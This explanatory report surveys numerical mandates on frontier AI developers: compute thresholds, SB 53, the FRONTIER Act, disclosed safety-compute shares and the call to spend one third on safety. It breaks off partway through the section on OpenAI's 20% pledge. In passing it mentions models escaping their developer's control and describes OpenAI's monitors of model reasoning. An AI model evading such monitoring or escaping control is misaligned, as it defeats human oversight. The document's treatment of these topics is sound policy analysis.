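# Numerical spending and evaluation mandates on AI developers: how they are set, contested and weakened

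## What is a numerical mandate on an AI developer?

A numerical mandate is a binding legal requirement stated as a quantity, such as a share of spending, a sum of money, a number of days or a level of computing power. Governments have long used such requirements in other fields, telling banks how much capital to hold and health insurers how much of their premium income to spend on medical care. In artificial intelligence (AI), they date from the 2020s and apply to the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, AI laws have mostly used numbers to define which companies they cover and how quickly those companies must report. Some legislators and researchers now want laws to set how much a company must spend on safety or how much testing it must do.

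### Compute, developers and safety work

The best-known number in AI law is a count of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer trains a model by running a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal values, called parameters. Most of the operations are floating-point operations, which is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, so the usual unit is the FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that several American laws and bills use.

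FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Even specialists mix them up. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, defines FLOPs as operations per second, but the thresholds in those laws are total numbers of operations.

"Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes them as large systems, trained on vast datasets, that people reuse across many applications. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Each law has its own definition of the term, so a company can be a frontier developer under one statute but not another.

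Safety research is harder to define and measure. When Anthropic measured its own safety work in 2026, it counted alignment (getting a model to act on the goals and values its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic added that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model. A company could therefore devote a large share of its staff to safety but only a small share of its compute. People can also dispute what counts as safety research, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

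Model evaluation means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers set it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and score the results. In red-teaming, they try to get past the model's safeguards, as an attacker would. How much testers find depends on how hard they try, because a model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed with better tools or more attempts. The elicitation budget is the computing power, time and staff effort they may use to bring out what a model can do.

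An evaluation mandate is a legal duty to test a model, or have it tested, to a stated extent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something close to one in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit it to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. The bill sets a number for which models must be tested, but largely leaves the amount of testing to the department.

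### Who must obey, and how much they must do

That bill shows why it helps to distinguish coverage thresholds from duty numbers. A coverage threshold determines who must obey a rule. A duty number sets how much a covered developer must do or spend, or how fast it must act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, has both. Its figure of 10^26 operations is a coverage threshold, and its 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is a duty number.

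*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced in the AGORA policy database, sets several numerical thresholds and deadlines. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million counts as "large" and has extra duties. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of its risk assessments for internal use of its own models every three months, unless it names another reasonable schedule. A risk counts as catastrophic if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

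None of these figures requires any particular amount of safety work. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing its approach to risk assessment, mitigation and the use of outside testers, but it sets its own thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous. As the law is written, a company with five people running tests could comply as fully as one with five hundred, provided each followed its own framework and described its work honestly. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call the law a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's non-partisan adviser, likewise describes the state's requirements as focused largely on public reporting.

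A dollar figure in a law may also serve only to determine which developers the law covers, without requiring any spending. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, according to a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would similarly cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts. A developer covered because of its research budget could still divide that budget as it likes.

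A spending floor requires a company to spend at least a set amount on a purpose, usually a share of a larger total. No jurisdiction appears to have enacted one for AI safety as of early December 2026. The closest measure is the proposed Frontier AI Safety Act, which California state senator Josh Becker announced in October. It would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). The report gives no percentage, and legislators cannot introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on December 7. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has also proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

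California is also considering a ceiling, which is different from a floor. In November 2026 the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design its own successors. The state could limit the fraction of a company's compute that goes to AI systems doing AI research. A company could comply fully with such a cap and put none of the freed compute into safety.

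### Why lawmakers reach for numbers

A legislature could require developers to be careful without setting any numbers. In September 2026, US senators were debating roughly this kind of requirement, under which companies would have had to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters could not immediately determine what would qualify as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

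Legal scholars call an open command of this kind a standard, and a precise one a rule. The law professor Louis Kaplow explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) that lawmakers give a rule its content when they issue it, while a court or agency gives a standard its content later, when it judges what people did. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the costs that result from this difference. A rule usually costs more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, while a standard costs more to follow and apply, because each company must guess what it requires and each adjudicator must work out the answer afresh. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

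Lawmakers write a rule once, whereas a standard has to be interpreted in every case, so rules save the most work where the same question arises often. There are few frontier AI developers, so settling a question in advance saves less work than it would for, say, drivers and speed limits. The kind of harm at issue does favour rules. A court that decides after a catastrophe what reasonable care would have been is too late to prevent it, and companies have hardly any earlier judgments to go by. They also know far more than any judge about what a given precaution would have cost them, which gives them an advantage in arguing over what was "reasonable".

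SB 53 gives a fair summary of what lawmakers hope to get from a numerical threshold. Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of who is covered and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Heim and Koessler defend training compute on similar grounds, arguing that a developer can estimate it before training starts and that a cloud provider can help check it without disclosing proprietary details.

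Any simple numerical threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of when a rule's content is decided, since lawmakers can also write a complicated rule in advance. A rule that combined compute, number of users and test results, for instance, would misclassify fewer models but be harder to apply. Heim and Koessler prefer to keep the number simple and use compute only as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, with closer evaluation determining which safeguards it needs. Whether this filter still picks out the right models is disputed.

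Even choosing what to count involves judgement. After the main training run, developers refine a model through fine-tuning on narrower data and through reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. SB 53 includes the computation used for both in its total. Heim and Koessler would exclude it, because developers repeat these steps many times and because, when they wrote in 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the computation used in the main run.

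Most laws mix rules and standards. SB 53 sets rules for who must report and when, but its requirements for what safety work to do are much closer to a standard.

### Regulating money or regulating results

A lawmaker can attach a number to a company's inputs or to the outcome. Input regulation sets what the company puts in, such as dollars, compute, staff or hours of testing. Outcome regulation sets the result, such as a level of harm or risk that the company must not exceed. Anthropic's draft bill includes an outcome test. According to Baker Botts, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it could foresee that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control would, in the near term, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

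The main argument for regulating results is that the public cares about them. A company that must reach a given level of safety can look for the cheapest way to do it, and gets no credit for wasted money. But the worst outcomes are rare. Baker Botts observes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. By that measure, a careless developer and a careful one have the same record. A regulator who wants to act before a disaster has to rely on a forecast, so even a threshold as exact as $1 billion depends on somebody's judgement of what is foreseeable.

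An auditor can check inputs now, before anything has gone wrong. If a minimum binds every competitor, no company loses ground to its rivals by paying for safety. The economist Gan has modelled a regulator that moves compute from customers to safety research early in a period of rapid AI progress. In the model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less pessimistic starting assumption. The model assumes that safety compute produces knowledge that lowers later risk. If that is wrong, or if companies use the compute badly, the benefit shrinks or disappears.

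Companies may also evade a mandate by relabelling what they spend on. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, supports the plan but warns that the law behind California's proposed cap must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the cap by relabelling their work. A floor on safety spending has the same weakness, because every team would want to call its work safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log all their computing work, recording what each job was for, and sort it into capabilities research and everything else. They concede that their basic method would not work against companies with a strong motive to cheat, but argue that tougher auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

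An evaluation mandate can regulate an input, such as the number of hours a law requires for testing, or a result, such as whether the model passes the tests a law requires before release.

### When a number changes

Dilution is any change that makes a numerical mandate cover fewer companies, require less of them or carry smaller penalties, whether or not the change is wise. It can be justified when the original number was wrong. For example, Heim and Koessler would raise a compute threshold if the models just above it turned out to pose little risk. They also see reason to lower one, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

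The motive for changing a number is harder to establish than the change itself. While SB 53 was in the legislature, its author raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists this among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Opponents got something they wanted, but that doesn't settle whether $100 million was the better figure or whether the change was regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. Other changes make mandates stricter. The deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days in an earlier federal proposal to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. California's advisers want to cut that state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters reported in *Newsom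 touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

A numerical mandate can be changed or weakened at five points. Sponsors can alter the number while drafting the bill, and a governor or president can demand a different one as a condition of signing it. A phase-in, a schedule under which a requirement starts late or rises in steps, can delay the mandate's effect. Companies may meanwhile jointly fail to prepare, so that the government finds enforcement too costly and relents, which economists call regulatory hold-up. When enforcing the mandate, an agency can read the definitions generously or seek only small fines. Lawmakers can later revise the number, and Congress can displace a state's number by passing a national law on the same matter, which is known as preemption.

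## Which numbers apply to AI developers now?

The European Union, South Korea and three American states now use training compute to decide which AI models fall under special safety rules. No American federal law does so. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam observed in *United States* in November 2026 that none had become law and that federal policy still relied mostly on voluntary arrangements.

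### The laws already passed

| Law | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Duty numbers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP; the EU can also designate smaller models | None | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold; incident deadlines vary with severity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus tests of how advanced and risky the system is | None for the safety duties | Risk assessment throughout the system's life | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
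| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year for "large" developers | Report incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; review the safety framework yearly; summarise risks from internal use every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year for "large" developers | Report incidents in 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation |
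| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 | A revenue test for "large" developers, similar to California's | Report incidents in 72 hours; outside audit every year | $3 million for a repeat violation |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations goes back to an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. The EU's is 10^25, and CSIS points out that the EU can also designate a smaller model it considers a systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can therefore fall under the European rules but not under any of the three state laws.

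New York and Illinois follow California in reserving some duties for large developers. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, describes how the duties are divided. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also write and publish a safety framework.

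The states differ more on third-party evaluation. According to CSIS, SB 53 and the RAISE Act make it optional for developers, while Illinois requires it. California added separate auditing laws in September 2026.

A reporting deadline applies only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident, so a shorter deadline does not guarantee more reports. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, California's 15-day deadline may never apply. The main federal bill would count the theft itself as an incident, so its 72-hour deadline, besides being shorter, would apply to more events.

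The penalties differ more than the thresholds do. For a company with $8 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $240 million. California's $1 million penalty is about an hour's revenue for that company, although the state could seek a separate penalty for each violation. South Korea's maximum would be negligible. A company that size has little financial reason to fear the smaller fines, though it may still care about the publicity or a court order.

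### The proposals in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. Anthropic has drafted an alternative bill, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) offers its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, as a basis for legislation.

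| Proposal | Compute threshold | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million for any frontier developer |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act: very large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending |
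| Anthropic's draft bill | Above 10^25 | Over a year, AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10^26 | At least $100 million spent on training AI models in the past year |

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has objected to Anthropic's lower compute threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier and that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about the compute figure, since a fixed threshold will catch more companies as computing gets cheaper. But Anthropic's proposal also has a financial test, so a start-up with $20 million in sales and a $200 million research budget would not be covered however much compute it used.

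The FRONTIER Act would add duties at each higher tier. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about any critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to inform a law enforcement agency.

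Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework. Each year they would have to review it and hire an independent auditor to check whether they were following it, and every three months they would have to send the department a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. They would also have to register with the government, and would owe $10,000 for each day they operated a frontier model without a current registration.

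The very large developers would face the closest supervision. Each would hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether its precautions were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether the answer was good enough. Within 30 days of the report, the developer would have to send the government its own account of the findings and publish a summary.

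These figures set how often the company is examined and how quickly it must respond, but not how thorough the examination must be. That depends on the verifier's professional judgement and on regulations the department has yet to write.

Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a similar clause in the June draft might be less strict than the state laws, which do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. But for a single continuing breach, the daily penalties would soon exceed any penalty in the state laws, reaching up to $365 million after a year.

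The largest penalties in the bill apply to developers in every tier. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could order the developer to stop building, releasing or using it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

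ARI's blueprint has fewer numbers, and several of them restrict the government. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would file quarterly reports on how far AI had taken over their research, including the share of compute used for autonomous work, and would report any major change within four business days. ARI modelled this schedule on the reports that listed companies file with the US financial regulator. The blueprint gives no amount for penalties.

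State legislators have used similar figures. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 had the same 10^26 threshold, heavier duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The similarity makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several states, but it is weak evidence that the figures are right, since legislators have largely worked from one another's texts.

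As of early December 2026, neither chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page tracking the bill, shows that it was referred to the House energy and commerce committee and the House science committee on the day it was introduced. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal one, whereas the July text would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on November 29 that the full revised text had not appeared, so the July figures remain the latest in published bill text.

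According to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which improves Trahan's position. But any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

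### How the FRONTIER Act counts spending

The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines "AI-related development expenditures" as money paid or incurred for the development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation of AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. This rule matters because much of the cost of AI is equipment. If a developer bought $900 million of training chips and spread the cost over six years, its reported costs would rise by only $150 million a year, or $450 million over three years. Under the bill, the whole $900 million would count at once, leaving the developer $100 million short of the large tier's spending test.

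The definition covers artificial intelligence in general, not only frontier models, so a carmaker that had trained a frontier model would also have to count its spending on driver-assistance software. The list does not include marketing or the cost of running a finished model for customers. Many companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, but the bill gives no method for dividing the cost of those chips between the two uses. A developer near the threshold would therefore have an incentive to assign more of the cost to serving customers.

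Spending on security and evaluation counts toward AI development expenditures. A developer that had spent $980 million on AI and then spent another $20 million on safety testing would enter the large tier because of the testing. Few companies will be that close to the threshold, but a legislator who used this definition to set a spending floor would have to account for the overlap. If a law required developers to spend, say, 5% of AI development expenditures on safety, the total would already include part of the safety budget.

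Spending is totaled over a rolling 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month, and includes spending by affiliates, which are companies under common control. Reaching $1 billion over that period takes an average of about $28 million a month. A developer that spent $100 million in its first year, $300 million in its second and $600 million in its third would reach the threshold exactly. It would fall below the threshold again if its later spending were low enough. A long window suits this industry because a company may make one very large purchase and then spend much less for a year.

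The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the upper tiers as tied to development spending but gives no reason for adding it to revenue. The likely reason is that revenue is a poor measure of how much AI a company builds. An airline with billions of dollars in revenue may do almost no AI development, while a research laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. The June draft relied on revenue alone, so a laboratory with less than $50 million in revenue would not have counted as a frontier developer, whatever it had trained.

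The July bill fixes part of that problem by removing the revenue test from the lowest tier. To fall into the upper tiers, a developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test. Adding the spending test can only make a tier smaller, so it excludes the airline but still doesn't cover the laboratory, whose revenue is too low. Anthropic's draft joins its two tests with "or", so heavy spending is enough by itself, and ARI drops the revenue test altogether.

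In the large tier, the revenue test has little effect on most companies, because $50 million over three years is only about $1.4 million a month, which any developer with a popular product will exceed. The test exempts only companies that spend heavily and sell almost nothing. The usual argument for sparing small firms does not apply to them, because a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an annual audit. A lack of sales also does not make a model safe. ARI argues that a model can reach dangerous capabilities while only its developer is using it.

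The exemption could matter more in the top tier. A developer with $12 billion of spending and $4 billion of revenue over three years would avoid the six-monthly assessments, even though it might be building models as capable as its larger rivals' models.

### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies show how these tests work together. All of them offer their models in Europe and the United States.

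Alder earns $8 billion a year, all from AI, and spends $5 billion a year developing AI, but it has never used more than 5 × 10^25 operations on any one model.

Birch is a start-up with no revenue. It has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It has spent $2 billion on AI over the past 36 months, including $1.2 billion in the past year, $700 million of it on training.

Cedar sells accounting software and earns $3 billion a year, $200 million of it from AI products. Another company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Cedar fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^24 more. Cedar spends $150 million a year on AI, including $40 million on training.

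| Rules | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California, New York and Illinois | Not covered | Basic duties only | Not covered |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Not covered | Covered if it meets the further tests | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Not covered | Lowest tier | Lowest tier at most |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
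| ARI's blueprint | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

Alder's models use five times as much compute as the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Anthropic's draft, and half as much as the threshold in the American laws. Over 36 months it has $24 billion of revenue and $15 billion of AI spending, well above the FRONTIER Act's highest tier. But the bill's financial tiers apply only to developers that pass the compute test, so Alder isn't covered. The compute test also applies to each model separately. Alder could train ten models at 5 × 10^25 operations each, using five times the American threshold in total, and still have no federal obligations.

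Birch meets every compute threshold. The states would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have to report incidents and publish information about its model, but not write a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would similarly keep it in the lowest tier because it has no revenue, even though it has spent twice what the large tier requires. Under Anthropic's draft, its $1.2 billion annual research budget would be enough for full coverage. ARI would cover it because it spent $700 million on training.

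Cedar is the hardest case because the answer depends on whose computing counts. The FRONTIER Act's total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts even when another company carried it out, the total for Cedar's model is 3.03 × 10^26 operations, and Cedar may be a frontier developer. If only Cedar's own work counts, the total is about 3% of the threshold. The second reading seems more natural because the bill defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, but the text is not entirely clear. Even on the first reading, the $450 million Cedar spent over 36 months would keep it out of the large tier.

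California's law counts the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so it doesn't cover Cedar. New York and Illinois have very similar definitions. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and Cedar used 1%. South Korea counts all the computation that has gone into a system over its history, so Cedar's small share may not exempt it there.

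A small increase in compute can greatly increase a developer's duties. If Alder trained its next model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, it would go from having no duties under the FRONTIER Act to having all of them, including the six-monthly assessments, with no change in its revenue or spending. A company in that position might keep its next model at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and try to improve it in ways the threshold does not measure.

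## How much do AI developers spend on safety, and how much have they been asked to spend?

AI companies disclose little about what they spend on safety, which a legislator would need to know before setting a minimum. When CBS News asked leading AI companies in 2025 what share of their computing power went to safety research, none gave a number. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released a few figures, but each measures something different.

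### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic published the most precise figures in September 2026. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) in a sample week in July went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for R&D carried out by AI agents, which are models that work through tasks largely on their own.

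Both percentages leave out the compute used to serve Anthropic's customers. If customers used 30% of the company's chips and R&D used the rest, safety work would take 4.2% of the total. But when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers the safety share. A single week also may not be typical. If a very large training run had started that Monday, the safety share would have dropped even if safety projects had used the same number of chips.

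The public currently has to rely on Anthropic's own reporting for these figures. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans for evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor them, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

That month, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review that the company had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The starting share is unknown, so this figure doesn't show how much of its computing OpenAI now uses for safety. A company that went from 2% to 9% and one that went from 15% to 22% could both report a shift of seven percentage points.

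A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had put the compute used by its new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model) being monitored. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and for all tool use by its Astra model. If those jobs took up a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring them would use another 2%.

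| Figure | What it counts | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 6% | Safety research and testing in one week | Compute used for AI R&D |
| Anthropic, 12% | The same work, when done by AI agents | Compute used for agents' R&D |
| OpenAI, 5% to 10% | Compute moved from training to safety, including monitoring | The company's computing resources |
| OpenAI, about 20% | The extra cost of monitoring | The inference compute being monitored |

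Even within one company, the share spent on safety depends on the choice of denominator. Dean and Larsen illustrate their disclosure scheme with an invented developer that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research such as safety, and 4% for classifiers that watch for misuse by customers. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. This developer could truthfully say that safety research gets 4% of its total compute, or 6% of its research compute. If it also counted the classifiers as safety, it could say 8% of its total compute.

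Measuring safety's share in money instead of compute would change the figure again. Suppose a company spends $8 billion a year on research computing and $2 billion on research staff. If safety gets 6% of the computing budget and 30% of the staff budget, it gets $1.08 billion, or about 11% of the combined $10 billion. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

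Compute is easier to verify than money. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, explains that an auditor would still have to check both that the compute a company discloses is being used as the company claims and that the company isn't hiding any other compute. Without the second check, an audit would miss a training run in an undeclared data centre.

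Somebody also has to decide which work counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for laws or pledges that would limit capabilities research. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work escape the limit, and they largely ignore activities that use little compute. Anthropic is similarly cautious in how it treats mixed work. Applying this approach to a spending floor would make cheating harder but deny companies credit for some useful work. A technique that made a model both more honest and more helpful might not count, so a company trying to reach its minimum would have a reason to prefer research with no commercial use.

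These percentages don't include the cost of delaying work to make it safer, which can be very high for a company competing to develop AI quickly but doesn't appear in a safety budget. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, and its largest planned run was still on hold in August.

Publications can be counted without companies' private data, but the counts measure published output rather than spending. An informal count used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 Google DeepMind papers, published up to 2025. Safety's share rose over time at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. The Anthropic result is doubtful because the count left out the company's separate alignment blog, where much of its safety research appears. Companies also keep most of their work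 on improving frontier models secret, which inflates safety's share of what they publish. The count also gave a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

### The call for one third

In October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. This is the best-known demand of its kind, and the paper's writers included the machine learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The same month, a statement from a meeting near Oxford asked developers to commit at least a third, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Its signatories included Bengio and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

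The same group repeated its call in *Science* in May 2024. In 2025 Hinton told CBS News that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety research, which is a different demand from a third of the budget. The original 2023 proposal covered "ethical use" as well as safety, so a company's spending on reducing racial bias, for example, could count towards the target without appearing in a figure like Anthropic's.

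Bengio, Hinton and colleagues give reasons for spending much more on safety, but they don't show how they arrived at one third, and their reasons would support a quarter or a half equally well. They estimated in *Science* that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that making models more capable will not by itself make them safe, and that some problems, such as how people can check the work of a system that knows more than they do, need research breakthroughs. Breakthroughs take time, so the work has to start well before dangerous systems exist.

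They do describe a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. This is best read as a claim that safety should be one of a developer's main priorities, pursued on a similar scale to building better models. A company that spent exactly a third on safety could still spend twice as much on everything else.

A round number can still be useful when nobody can calculate the right one, provided that lawmakers know roughly what it would require of developers. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety. To raise safety's share to one third without buying more chips, it would have to cut its other research from 94 units to 67, or by 29%. To do so without cutting other research, it would have to expand its total to 141 units and give 47 of them to safety, nearly eight times as much as before. The first option would slow the company's progress, and the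 second would require a lot of money and many safety projects worth running.

The one-third rule would apply whether or not the danger was growing. In August 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposed an approach that depends on the danger. Policymakers would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources out of the risky activity.

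A company could put those resources into research that makes automation safer, by improving the models or by helping society withstand the harm they might do. It could instead use them to spread AI's benefits, by putting compute and staff into serving customers and building new applications. As with California's proposed cap, a company could therefore respond without spending anything extra on safety.

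IFP's approach avoids imposing a cost before there is evidence of danger, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a company has crossed the threshold, and on safety projects being ready to use the resources. A permanent minimum would fund research in advance, including some that turned out to be unnecessary.

Dean and Larsen's plan would limit capabilities research directly. In their example, the invented developer cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. Safety and similar research rises from 4% of total compute to 11%, which is about 37% of the compute then used for research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments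 to use it to agree on something more durable.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to a new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.

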